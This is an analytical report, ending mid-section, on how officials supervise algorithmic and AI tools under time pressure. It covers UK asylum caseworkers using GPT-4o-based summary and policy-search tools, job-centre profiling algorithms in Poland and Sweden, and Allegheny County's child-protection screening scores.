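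In the survey, 84% of decision makers said senior managers prioritised quantity, 2% said quality and 11% said both. Senior managers told the inspectors that the two were equally important. Of the decision makers, 86% disagreed that the targets were set at the right level, and 26% said they regularly met them.

These answers come from 252 people. The Home Office had 2,028 full-time-equivalent asylum caseworkers at the end of 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Sheffield asks about asylum applications* (2026), so roughly one in eight replied. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond, especially since the survey closed on 7 August, just after the targets went up. The survey is good evidence that many officials felt pressure to produce more, but weaker evidence of how managers judged their work.

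### The two-hour interview

In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour limit for substantive interviews. Tuckett says interviewers were later allowed up to 30 more minutes with approval from a technical specialist, who supports decision makers and assesses their work. The Home Office replied that a more flexible model had been in place since November 2024, allowing at least two and a half hours and up to three where necessary.

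The Home Office says the two-hour limit formally ended months before the survey. Yet 195 of the 241 decision makers the question applied to disagreed that the "two-hour target" gave them enough time. If the Home Office is right, some units may not have adopted the new model, or staff may have felt managers still expected them to finish in two hours.

Between 54% and 62% of interviews in the six months to November 2025 lasted more than two hours. The Home Office said the average was two hours and one minute. Both figures can be correct if many interviews ran slightly over and others finished early. An average close to the limit does not show that applicants with complicated claims had enough time.

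The inspectors found case files in which interviewers asked applicants to keep their answers short and failed to explore important facts. An internal Home Office review in autumn 2024 had found the same problems, with time pressure given as the reason. This is the inspection's most direct evidence that a lack of time damaged the work, although nobody compared the results of longer and shorter interviews.

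Short interviews can also create more work. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7% of completed interviews required another one. The rate was 2.1% in the 2021 inspection, when there was no time limit. The rules for calling applicants back had also changed, so the time limit may not explain the whole increase. Tuckett also reports an expectation that no more than 15% of interviews would need a second session, but the Home Office denied having a target. If every extra session took an hour, the 17.7% rate would add nearly 11 minutes to the average case.

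An AI summary cannot supply information that the interview failed to draw out. If an applicant never gets to describe an arrest, it will be missing from both the transcript and the summary, so even a careful comparison of the two will not reveal the omission.

### Staff who leave within a year

Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision makers left, an annual turnover rate of 42.2%. The Home Office replied that the rate was lower than in 2021. But turnover had fallen to 26% in the first year of a retention payment introduced in 2022, before rising again. Decision makers typically left after about 11 months, and 70% of those surveyed wanted to leave immediately or within a year.

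The Home Office recruited more than 800 decision makers in 2023 without testing whether they had the skills to analyse evidence and write decisions. In the survey, 44% of respondents said they had received no mentoring. Inexperience is a particular problem when staff use AI, because they have to recognise when its answers are incomplete.

High turnover also makes it hard to tell how much of the poor quality was due to lack of time. Tuckett blames the emphasis on output, but also rushed recruitment, shortened training, the way interviews were organised and weak quality checks. The inspection shows that pressure and poor quality occurred together. The patent studies followed the same examiner before and after a cut in hours, but the inspectors had no such comparison.

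### Grants without enough evidence

In August and September 2025, a central Home Office team examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum. It concluded that 37 (79%) lacked enough evidence for a decision and were therefore probably wrong. Routine sampling suggested that only about 6% of all decisions were probably wrong.

The sample was small and contained no refusals. Tuckett does not say whether the team chose the cases at random. Even if it did, the true share among the 348 could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 88%. Some or all of the 37 people may still have had a right to asylum, since further questions might have produced the missing evidence.

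The difference between grants and refusals cannot alone explain the gap between 79% and 6%. If 79% of grants were wrong, an overall rate of 6% would require grants to make up less than a tenth of decisions. The central team may have picked doubtful cases or applied a stricter standard. Routine checks may also miss many unsupported grants.

Time pressure could encourage decision makers to grant asylum if grants take less work to justify than refusals, as patent examiners' decisions suggest. Eleven of the 102 asylum cases the inspectors read had gone through a streamlined process, and many of these had no separate note explaining the decision. The Home Office said staff recorded their reasons elsewhere in the computer system, and that adult asylum units stopped using the process in August 2025. In the survey, 38% of decision makers agreed that their training had equipped them to write grants,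 and 26% agreed that it had equipped them to write refusals.

Refusals had faults too. A Home Office unit reviews some refusals before the appeal reaches a tribunal, and 74% of those it withdrew in 2024 were incorrect or partly flawed. This is not the error rate for all refusals, since those it did not withdraw were presumably sounder. Mistaken grants of asylum, like wrongly granted visas, are not discovered this way.

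### Two AI tools and their pilots

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool writes a short summary of an interview transcript. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers questions about a country by finding and summarising the Home Office's policy notes. Both use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by campaigners at the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London.

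The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the 2024 pilots. Each took place in two decision-making units, where some officials used the tool and others worked without it. The summary pilot had two phases.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
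| Officials in the comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The search tool saved 37 minutes, about 12 before the interview and 25 while officials were writing the decision. The summaries saved 23 minutes, or 32% of the time that the comparison group spent reviewing transcripts, so officials took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without one.

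Participants recorded the details of their own cases, so the times may be inaccurate. The Home Office chose units that were available rather than representative, and it published no margins of error. The comparison group for summaries was especially small, so a few slow readers or long interviews could have affected the result.

Technical specialists checked every summary before decision makers saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information, and staff handled those cases without a summary. The evaluation does not describe the errors, so they could include both minor ones, such as a misspelled town, and ones likely to change a decision, such as a missing account of torture.

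In the evaluation's published survey results, 23% of users were also not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people responded, so the figure represents about six people. The Home Office left out the second phase's survey because only six participants replied. The result is a reason to ask more users, but it does not show how many asylum staff distrust the tool.

The Home Office checked some of the decisions with its usual grading system and found no effect on quality, as similar proportions passed with and without the tools. It did not say how many it checked, so even a substantial effect might have gone unnoticed. More importantly, the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the pilot tested what happens when officials receive summaries that someone else has checked.

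### Did the saving include a full check?

The evaluation does not show whether the officials who took 49 minutes read the whole transcript. The Home Office says that nobody could decide a case from the summary alone and that the tool replaced no part of the process. Users told researchers that the tool refreshed their memory and helped them understand the claim. Someone who already knows the outline of a claim may read the transcript faster, so officials could have saved some of the time and still read all of it.

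The Open Rights Group opinion is more sceptical. It argues that if officials had to study the entire transcript to confirm the summary, it would be hard to see how the tool saved any time. It suggests that officials are probably not required to read everything in full and will rely on the summary to some extent. This argument goes further than the evidence, because it treats confirming the summary as the only reason to read a transcript that officials have to read anyway. But the opinion identifies a real weakness in the Home Office's figures, which do not distinguish time saved by reading faster from time saved by reading less.

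Some pilot users said the tool saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript the information came from, presumably because they were trying to check it. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. References would help officials verify the information in a summary but would not help them find omissions.

The 23 minutes also do not appear to include the time specialists spent screening the summaries. A specialist might need more than 23 minutes to read the transcript closely enough to find omissions, in which case the work would shift to the specialist and the office would save no time overall.

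Specialists probably do not screen every AI-written summary now. The Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, answered an April 2026 parliamentary question about how the department would keep incomplete and inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers. He said that decision makers must read all the evidence, that quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that the department was setting up ways to report problems. He did not rule out specialist screening of individual summaries, but he did not mention it when he had an obvious opportunity to do so.

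If the error rate is still 9%, nine in every 100 summaries that officials now receive are faulty, and the pilot's users would never have seen those nine. The tool may have improved since 2024, but Norris gave the pilot figures when asked about error rates in another question.

The Home Office's quality checks cannot replace screening, because the department aims to sample 2% of decisions, down from 3.5%. Of 1,000 decisions, 90 might involve a faulty summary, and the sample would include about two of them. The checks may also be unreliable. In the year to October 2025, senior caseworkers rechecked technical specialists' quality assessments of decisions and rated only 38% satisfactory.

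### How saved time can become a higher target

When a tool saves time, an office can let officials check more carefully or require more decisions from them. In a hypothetical example, an official works 35 hours a week and finishes five cases, spending seven hours on each. Two tools together save 60 minutes per case, as the pilots suggest. If the target stays at five cases, the official gains five hours a week. Spending another 23 minutes on each transcript would take less than two of those hours.

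If the manager raises the target to six cases, they will take 36 hours even with the tools, leaving the official an hour short before any additional checking. Reading every transcript as slowly as before would add two hours and 18 minutes, so the easiest way to keep up is to trust the summary.

An average time saving is also a poor guide to difficult cases. A target based on it leaves officials less time for long, confused interviews as well as short, clear ones. But the AI summaries of long, confused interviews may be worse, so officials should spend more time on them.

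A later study of working times could make the higher target look reasonable. If staff have stopped reading transcripts closely, timing their work will show that they can complete six cases a week. To check whether they are still doing the work properly, the study would also have to measure how many faulty summaries they catch.

If officials spent the 23 minutes on a full check in every case, and 9% of summaries were faulty, they would spend more than four hours for each fault they found. That could seem wasteful to a manager who counts decisions, but it could still be worthwhile because asylum officials decide whether to protect someone from persecution. A wrong refusal may also lead to an appeal, which takes up the time of Home Office staff and judges.

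Some increase in the target might still be justified. If the policy search tool takes an official straight to the right page of a long country note, the official saves time and can still read that page in full. Saving time this way is safer than reading less of the interview, although a search tool can also miss a relevant passage.

There is no good evidence that the Home Office raised its targets because the tools save time. The search tool had reached all units by July 2025, when the targets rose, but Tuckett does not connect the two. The summary tool became operational nine months later, so officials were not yet saving time with it. The Home Office could have raised the targets in expectation of future savings, but there is no mention of this in the inspection report or the ministers' answers.

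The search tool was rolled out to every unit, but only 38% of decision makers in the inspectors' survey had used it. Managers attributed the lack of awareness of the tool to the introduction of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at around the same time. Of the 137 people who gave an opinion on whether AI tools had made them more productive, 40% agreed and 28% disagreed. Their answers covered any AI tool they had used, but are much less encouraging than the average saving of 37 minutes.

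The evidence also doesn't show that the time saved has gone into more careful work. The inspectors found no new emphasis on quality alongside the higher output targets, and the Home Office has continued to present AI mainly as a way to increase productivity. It could clarify how the saved time is used by publishing the output targets from before and after each tool was introduced, along with how long officials spend reading transcripts.

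### What the inspectors found about AI

Apart from the survey, the inspection report has only one paragraph on AI. In it, Tuckett says that the use of AI is in its infancy and that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability vary. In the survey, 52% of those who gave an opinion agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, while 15% disagreed. Only six people had used the summary tool, which was not yet in general use.

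The inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In the survey, 15% of decision makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones, but the published results do not show which tools they used or how.

The inspectors do not say whether officials turned to these tools because they were short of time or because they found writing difficult. Unofficial use is harder to supervise. The Home Office logs the questions staff ask its search tool, but it may have no record of what an official typed into ChatGPT. Limiting official AI tools would not necessarily make overworked staff write everything themselves, because they could use unofficial ones instead.

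The inspectors collected their evidence before the summary tool's launch, so they could not measure its effect on decisions. They did not measure the search tool's effect either. Their report describes conditions in which staff might rely too much on AI, but it cannot show that AI caused the low quality scores, which predated general use of either tool.

### The legal opinion and the ministers' answers

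In the Open Rights Group opinion, lawyers working for the campaign group conclude from public information that the Home Office's use of the tools risks being unlawful in several ways. An official who relies on a summary that leaves out an important fact may fail to consider relevant evidence. If the summary contains an error, the decision may rest on a mistake of fact. They also think fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the tools and show them the output. No court has ruled on the opinion.

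The paper describes how "time-stressed" officials could come to depend on the summaries even if the rules forbid it. It recommends clear guidance, links to the source material, and a record showing that officials have looked at it. Such a record could show that an official never opened the transcript, but not whether one who did had enough time to read it.

They also criticise the pilot for judging quality by whether cases had similar outcomes with and without the tools. This seems to misread the evaluation, which used the Home Office's quality grades. But they are right that the Home Office should have tested whether the tools identified the relevant facts. A quality checker who reads only a well-written decision may not realise that it omits something important the applicant said.

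Ministers say officials have to read all the evidence before deciding, while Alsherif and Deen say caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the original. These statements could both be accurate, because a duty to read the file is different from a requirement to compare it with the summary and correct any errors. Either duty helps only if the output target leaves caseworkers enough time to carry it out.

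If an official fails to check an AI-written summary, the applicant cannot check it instead. Applicants and their lawyers can obtain the interview transcript but do not see the summary. Norris said in April 2026 that the Home Office gives applicants no details of its tools. An applicant might recognise from a refusal letter that the official had overlooked something, but would then have to appeal to correct it.

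The summary tool arrived later than planned. In November 2025 Norris expected a full roll-out in the new year. On 28 April 2026 he told Parliament in one answer that the tool had become operational the previous day, and in another that it was not yet operational. The second answer was probably out of date, since Alsherif and Deen also date the full roll-out to April. The Home Office had promised further evaluation. In June it accepted all three of the chief inspector's recommendations, which included giving quality a central place alongside productivity.

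Norris told Parliament in March 2026 that the Home Office was also developing an assistant to help caseworkers write asylum letters. If the assistant drafts reasons for refusal, an official who has read only the summary could sign a fluent letter that fails to account for whatever the summary left out.

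## Job centres in Poland and Sweden: how often staff change an algorithm's profile

Employment services in Poland and Sweden have used algorithms to decide how much help unemployed people should get. Polish staff overruled the algorithm in fewer than 4% of cases, and Swedish caseworkers did so in 13.5%. But Polish staff could also change a profile by entering different answers, and the override figures do not include those changes. In Sweden, jobseekers were slightly less likely to find work if they met a caseworker who often overruled the algorithm. The higher Swedish rate therefore may not mean that Swedish staff checked more carefully.

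### How Poland sorted the unemployed

Poland introduced profiling in 2014, in job centres that had little help to offer. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on an *active labour market programme* (training, subsidised jobs and similar support). Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, explain that about 90% of the unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority, so staff largely decided who got the few places. The labour ministry wanted more influence over those choices but had no direct authority over job centres, which local governments ran.

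The profiling software used 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and sex, came from the person's registration, and a member of staff entered the other 16 during an interview. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the system's abolition, the questions sounded open-ended but staff had to pick answers from a list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options.

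Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant a person seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". It multiplied them by set coefficients, compared the result with fixed boundaries and recommended one of three profiles. Staff could accept the profile or choose another. The shares in the table come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*.

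| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement, and some other services if staff could justify them |
| II | 65% | The full range, including training and subsidised work, as far as funds allowed |
| III | 33% | No regular programmes, only special schemes that hardly existed in practice |

People in profile II could lose their entitlements if they did not cooperate, while those in profile III did not have to look for work. A person the software wrongly put in profile III therefore escaped some obligations but lost access to almost all help. Under the 2014 law, unemployed people had no right to know how the software reached its result or to demand that a human intervene, although many complained through administrative courts and procedures.

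However, it is hard to say what counted as a wrong profile. The law required help to suit the person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had done no statistical analysis of those needs or people's chances of finding work. It had adjusted the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. In 2015 it quietly changed the targets to 70% for profile II and 15% for each of the others, and expected this to affect the profiles of hundreds of thousands of people.

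Staff reviewing a profile therefore had no accurate prediction to check it against, and nobody could calculate how often they caught errors. Staff could move a deserving person from profile III to profile II, but doing so did not fund another training place.

### Two figures for Polish overrides

The best-known figure is that staff left about 99.4% of profiles unchanged. AlgorithmWatch similarly reports that staff overrode the algorithm in just under one case in 100, citing "some early statistics" without stating the period or the number of decisions. The ministry probably collected these statistics, since it wrote a report on why staff changed profiles in 2014.

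Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share of corrected profiles below 4%, citing *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022). Both figures could be right if staff became more willing to change profiles after the first months. For every 1,000 profiles, staff openly changed about six by the lower figure and fewer than 40 by the higher one.

AlgorithmWatch says staff mostly lacked the time to consider the profiles in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. As with the British enforcement tool, they had to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it. Niklas adds that the rules made a person's category difficult to change.

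Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff rarely overruled the algorithm. They found that staff were reluctant to do so even though they were critical of it, so trust in the software was not the main reason for the low rate. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

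In *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on human oversight has focused too much on people's cognitive limits. She identifies four groups of factors that affect how well staff can supervise an algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

Other accounts of the Polish system suggest how these factors could work. The policy was ambiguous because the ministry described the profile as advice but also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions. Organisational factors include working conditions and managers, and professionalism could include whether staff see the decision as their own responsibility. The technology mattered because the software prompted staff for a reason only when they disagreed with the profile, and hid how it scored the answers.

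Lack of time was one of several reasons staff accepted a profile. There is no comparison of override rates in busy and quiet job centres. Longer interviews would have helped staff who did not have time to consider a case properly. They would have helped less when staff already thought the profile was wrong but did not want to justify the change to their supervisor.

Staff also differed in how they used the profile. Niklas describes many who treated the computer's answer as final, others who used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some who adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person wanted. A national override rate averages across all three approaches.

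### Changing the answers instead of the profile

Staff could get a different profile without overriding the software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that staff sometimes influenced the result through the data they entered. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it.

The questionnaire left staff plenty of room for judgement. For one question, they could record only one main reason why a person had registered. According to the ministry's handbook, the right reason was wanting help to find a job, but registration also gave unemployed people free health insurance. If a woman said she needed both a job and insurance for her medical treatment, staff had to decide which reason to record.

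Interviewers also asked people what they could do to improve their chances of finding work. Under the handbook, every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" counted as a sign of a good attitude. Acceptable answers included working without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one. A sympathetic interviewer could keep prompting until the person mentioned something on the list, while a hurried one could record the first reply.

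To steer the result reliably, staff had to know roughly how the answers affected the score. The ministry kept the scoring secret, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to it in court and published it. Staff may also have learned from experience which answers led to which profile.

Steering, in which staff choose different answers to change the profile, makes the acceptance rate even less informative. Suppose staff openly change six profiles out of 1,000 and steer another 50. The records would show a 99.4% acceptance rate, although staff had influenced 5.6% of the results. Nobody has measured how common steering was in Poland, so the real number could be much smaller or larger than 50.

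An official who steers the result has at least formed a view before seeing the recommendation, and the laboratory experiments suggest that this protects against copying the algorithm's errors. Choosing a different answer takes less time than writing a justification, so a heavy caseload could make steering more attractive. But an official with no time to listen to the jobseeker is unlikely to have a well-founded view.

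Steering could also harm people. Job-centre representatives who helped design the questionnaire thought it useful partly because it reduced the number of people with access to programmes when their offices were short of staff and money. An overworked office could have pushed difficult clients into profile III for the same reason. There is no evidence on how often that happened, and such evidence would be hard to find because the recorded answers would fit the profile.

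Steering hides the system's failures from the people who run it. If staff keep choosing a less accurate answer because the accurate one gives an absurd result, the ministry sees only that they agreed with the profile. Anyone who later uses the file may also assume the answer is accurate.

### Why Poland abandoned profiling

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The scoring treated men and women differently, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal on the narrower ground that parliament should have specified the personal data in the law itself instead of leaving it to a minister. The Tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government withdrew profiling in 2019. As with the British visa tool,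 the legal challenge was not about how much time staff had.

### A chance meeting with a Swedish caseworker

The Swedish Public Employment Service began using its algorithm in 2020. In the working paper *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied what happened when caseworkers departed from the algorithm's recommendations.

The algorithm estimates how likely a person is to find work within six months without help. It uses 26 pieces of information, including age, education, previous unemployment and the income and unemployment rate of the person's postcode area. It then recommends an independent job search, job search assistance from a private company, or intensive support such as vocational training or language courses. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score behind it.

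The version in use in 2022 classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on postcode data and distinguished poorly between people who lived in the same area. The records used to train it were also faulty. A manual check found that 20–25% of files mentioned a job or full-time course missing from the outcome data.

People usually register online and book a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get. The service assigns these meetings almost at random, so strict and lenient caseworkers should meet similar people, and differences in how those people fare later are likely to come from the caseworkers' decisions. Rambjer checked characteristics such as age, sex and education and found no important differences between the jobseekers whom different caseworkers met.

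The main sample has 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. It excludes people under 25 and people served by local offices, often because they needed an interpreter or could not use the online system. The results therefore do not cover some of the people a standard recommendation is least likely to suit.

### What caseworkers changed

The table shows where caseworkers sent people after each recommendation, using a slightly larger version of the sample.

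| Algorithm's recommendation | Sent to search independently | Sent to job search assistance | Sent to intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search independently | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Rambjer counts a decision as an override if the caseworker chose a programme when the algorithm recommended independent search, or the reverse. By this definition, caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations. They overrode only 9% of recommendations to search independently, but more than half of the recommendations for a programme. Overall, they moved more people into programmes than out of them, which raised the share in a programme from 9.5% to 12.7%.

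The rules for disagreeing with the algorithm depended on its recommendation. To move someone into job search assistance against its advice, a caseworker needed a committee's approval, and the table shows no such cases. Most people also had not been unemployed long enough to qualify. When the algorithm recommended job search assistance, managers strongly advised caseworkers to follow it, and those who did not had to record a reason. Even so, only about a third of the people recommended for job search assistance ended up in it.

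For job search assistance, Swedish caseworkers had a similar duty to give a reason and often disagreed with the algorithm anyway, so the duty alone probably doesn't explain why Polish staff overrode it so rarely. The fear of supervisors that AlgorithmWatch describes may have made the requirement a stronger deterrent in Poland, or Polish staff may have had less time to write the explanation.

The Swedish override figures are estimates. The records do not contain the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer inferred it from recorded reasons, referrals to local offices and whether the person started a programme within three months. If a caseworker wanted to send someone on a course but the person found a job before it began, the case could count as an override. This may explain part of the high rate for intensive support, where caseworkers appear to have overridden 74% of the recommendations.

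Another part of the study tests more directly whether the recommendation influenced caseworkers. The recommendation changes abruptly at a cut-off score, but people just above and just below the cut-off are almost the same. If caseworkers followed the algorithm in borderline cases, the share of people they sent to programmes should have changed abruptly there too. It changed smoothly, so the recommendation apparently made no difference to these decisions.

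Caseworkers left 86.5% of recommendations unchanged, but they may have reached many of the same decisions without the algorithm. The test at the cut-off cannot rule out that the algorithm influenced decisions about people further from the cut-off.

Swedish caseworkers, like those in Poland, could change the data by updating a person's details and running the algorithm again if new information came up in the meeting. At the first meeting, this changed the recommendation in 5% of cases where the person already had a score from registration. The rules openly allowed such updates, but the figure does not distinguish between corrections of mistakes and changes made to get a different recommendation.

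### Did the overrides help?

A Swedish caseworker could improve on the algorithm even when its prediction was right, because the person least likely to find a job is not always the one whom a programme would help most. In Rambjer's model, the service should offer someone a programme if

α(1 − *y*) + (1 − α)γ > *s*.

Here *y* is the person's chance of finding work without help, γ is how much the programme would increase that chance, α is the weight the service gives to need, and *s* is a threshold that depends on the budget. The algorithm estimates only *y*.

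Suppose one jobseeker has a 20% chance of finding work and a programme would raise it to 22%. Another has a 40% chance, which the programme would raise to 60%. The algorithm puts the first person ahead. But if the service gives need a weight of 0.3 and the programme's benefit a weight of 0.7, the first person scores about 0.25 and the second 0.32. A caseworker who gave the place to the second would then be right to override the algorithm.

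The overrides mostly did not improve on the algorithm's recommendations. Rambjer looked at people whom caseworkers told to search for work independently, and measured how many had full-time work within six months. A caseworker who is good at recognising who can manage alone should have a high rate. On average, caseworkers' rates were 1.3 percentage points lower than the estimated rate if they had followed the algorithm and assigned the same share of people to independent search. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The algorithm's advantage over random selection was only 1.8 points, so the overrides lost most of that gain.

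Rambjer then compared the employment of everyone who met a caseworker, including people sent to programmes. The basic equation was

chance of full-time work = constant + *b* × caseworker's override rate in other cases + adjustment for the algorithm's recommendations.

The estimate of *b* for work within six months was −0.105. At the average override rate of 13.5%, this implies that full-time employment was about 1.4 percentage points lower than it would have been with no overrides. After twelve months, the estimated effect on employment was smaller and could have been due to chance, but total earnings were still about 3% lower.

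People on a programme may have less time to look for work, so sending more people to programmes could reduce employment for a while. Rambjer found that this explained only a minority of the six-month effect, and that most of it came from caseworkers choosing different people for programmes than the algorithm would have. Training may still have benefits after twelve months, the longest period the main results cover.

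The reasons caseworkers recorded show that some overrides were based on good information. In these cases, the algorithm recommended job search assistance and the caseworker told the person to search independently. For comparison, an estimated 55.6% of all jobseekers would find full-time work within six months if they searched independently.

| Reason for the override | People | In full-time work within six months |
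|---|---|---|
| Already had some work or a job starting soon | 1,164 | 79% |
| Caseworker thought they would find work | 502 | 62% |
| Jobseeker declined the help | 195 | 24% |

A caseworker who learns that someone starts a job next month has important information that the algorithm lacks. Predictions that a person would soon find work were also more accurate than chance. But fewer than a quarter of those who declined help found full-time work, so caseworkers may have been too willing to let them decline.

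Accepting a refusal may also have been quicker. If a jobseeker kept refusing a suitable programme, the caseworker was supposed to refer the case to a separate unit that decided on sanctions. A hurried caseworker could avoid a dispute by recording that the person had declined, but Rambjer did not test this explanation.

The overrides also made immigrants' and natives' access to programmes more equal. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. By Rambjer's measure, this difference was larger than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers changed these shares to 15.3% and 12.7%, mainly by sending more natives to programmes. Natives who met caseworkers with high override rates were less likely to be in work after six months, while there was no clear effect on immigrants. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much the service values equal access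 to programmes compared with getting people into jobs.

### Comparing the two countries

| | Poland, 2014–2019 | Sweden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Open overrides | Under 4%, and under 1% in early statistics | 13.5% |
| Rules for disagreeing | Staff had to justify any change | A committee or a recorded reason for some changes, free choice for others |
| Time per person | Not measured, but staff said they lacked time | Not measured |
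| Consequences for staff | Some feared their supervisors' reaction | No similar fear reported |
| Effect of overrides on jobs | Unknown | Slightly negative at six months |

Caseworkers' jobs also differed. Swedish caseworkers mainly assessed people and decided on programmes, while private companies helped people search for jobs and another unit monitored whether they were looking for work. Polish job centres registered the unemployed, checked their entitlements, paid benefits and ran the programmes. Staff there may have had less attention for a profile, but they also knew which programmes had places left, which could affect whether changing the profile seemed worthwhile.

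Neither country's data can show whether more time would have led staff to catch more errors. Rambjer counted decisions per caseworker, and those who did better than the algorithm had about as many as those who did worse (184 compared with 176). But these counts cover only the decisions in the sample, and they don't measure how long meetings lasted or how much other work each caseworker had. The caseworkers who did better were not clearly more experienced, but they overrode the algorithm somewhat less often, in 12.2% of cases compared with 13.9%.

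Rambjer mentions meeting length only as a possible explanation for one result. Recommendations for job search assistance went to people who had been unemployed for months, and their follow-up meetings were typically longer than first meetings. The extra time may have helped caseworkers recognise who would soon find work. Having to record a reason may also have made them more careful, so the result cannot be attributed to time alone.

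Austria's employment service planned a system that would estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and give caseworkers a second opinion. Critics feared that caseworkers with little time would treat it as the first opinion and not form their own. Something similar happened in the Polish job centres where staff regarded the computer's answer as final. In Sweden, the recommendation also usually came first, because the algorithm scored most people when they registered, before they had met anyone. Yet it had no visible influence on borderline decisions, so officials who see the recommendation first do not always adopt it.

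Sweden's employment service could use its booking system to test the effect of meeting length. The system already matches jobseekers with caseworkers more or less at random, so the service could also randomly give some jobseekers a longer first meeting, then compare how often caseworkers overrode the algorithm and how many people found work. Longer meetings would be worth the cost if they also made caseworkers better at choosing which recommendations to override, but not necessarily if they only increased the number of overrides.

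## Child-protection hotlines: when staff catch the algorithm's mistakes

Swedish caseworkers who overruled their algorithm mostly did worse than it would have. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. When a software fault gave them wrong risk scores, they often made the decisions that the correct scores would have supported. A randomised trial in Colorado also found less harm to children when staff could see a score, even though staff did not simply follow it. Both results count against the claim that human review is always a formality. But neither study varied caseloads, so they cannot show whether overloaded staff would have done as well.

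### Deciding whether to investigate

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a child-protection agency has to decide whether to send an investigator. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports that American agencies receive about four million of these calls a year, and that staff often have only minutes to decide. Agencies cannot visit every family. A child may remain in danger if staff wrongly close a report, but an unnecessary investigation puts a family through an intrusive inquiry and leaves the investigator less time for other cases.

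Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It searches public records about the family, such as earlier child-welfare cases, court records and benefit claims. The first version used these records, but not the caller's account, to estimate how likely a child was to be removed from home or reported again, and gave the family a score from 1 to 20.

A staff member called a screener takes the call, can look up the same records, and enters the details of the report before the score appears. The screener then recommends whether to investigate. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the software labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, but staff could still close the report with a supervisor's approval. Disagreeing with a high score therefore took more work than agreeing with it, as with some visa ratings in Britain.

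### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

For more than two years, some of the tool's database searches wrongly returned zeros, so its scores could leave out parts of a family's history. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could still find the correct information in the records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova) used the fault to study how staff responded to wrong scores, comparing the score shown to staff with the one the model would have produced from correct data.

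The study covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's introduction. It leaves out reports that staff had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

| Reports | Share that staff chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All reports, before and after the tool | about 45% |
| Correct score high enough for a "mandatory" label, before the tool | 58% |
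| Correct score high enough for a "mandatory" label, after the tool | 71% |
| Labelled "mandatory" on the screen | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" on the screen by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 on the screen, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on the screen, all others | around 30% |

Staff closed 43% of the reports that the software had wrongly labelled "mandatory", compared with 34% of all reports with that label. So they were more willing to seek a supervisor's approval when the label was wrong, though they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families.

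Staff were better at dealing with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated those that should have scored higher about twice as often as the rest. When the correct score was high enough for a "mandatory" label, the displayed score made little difference to how often staff investigated, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' findings suggest these decisions were sensible. In the same group, the agency later provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but to only 15% of the other investigated families.

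If a missing label made so little difference, it is unclear why investigations of the highest-risk families rose from 58% to 71% when staff began using the tool. The tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general, even when the score was wrong. The families with the most understated scores may also have had the most alarming records, which staff could see for themselves.

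### What counts as catching a mistake?

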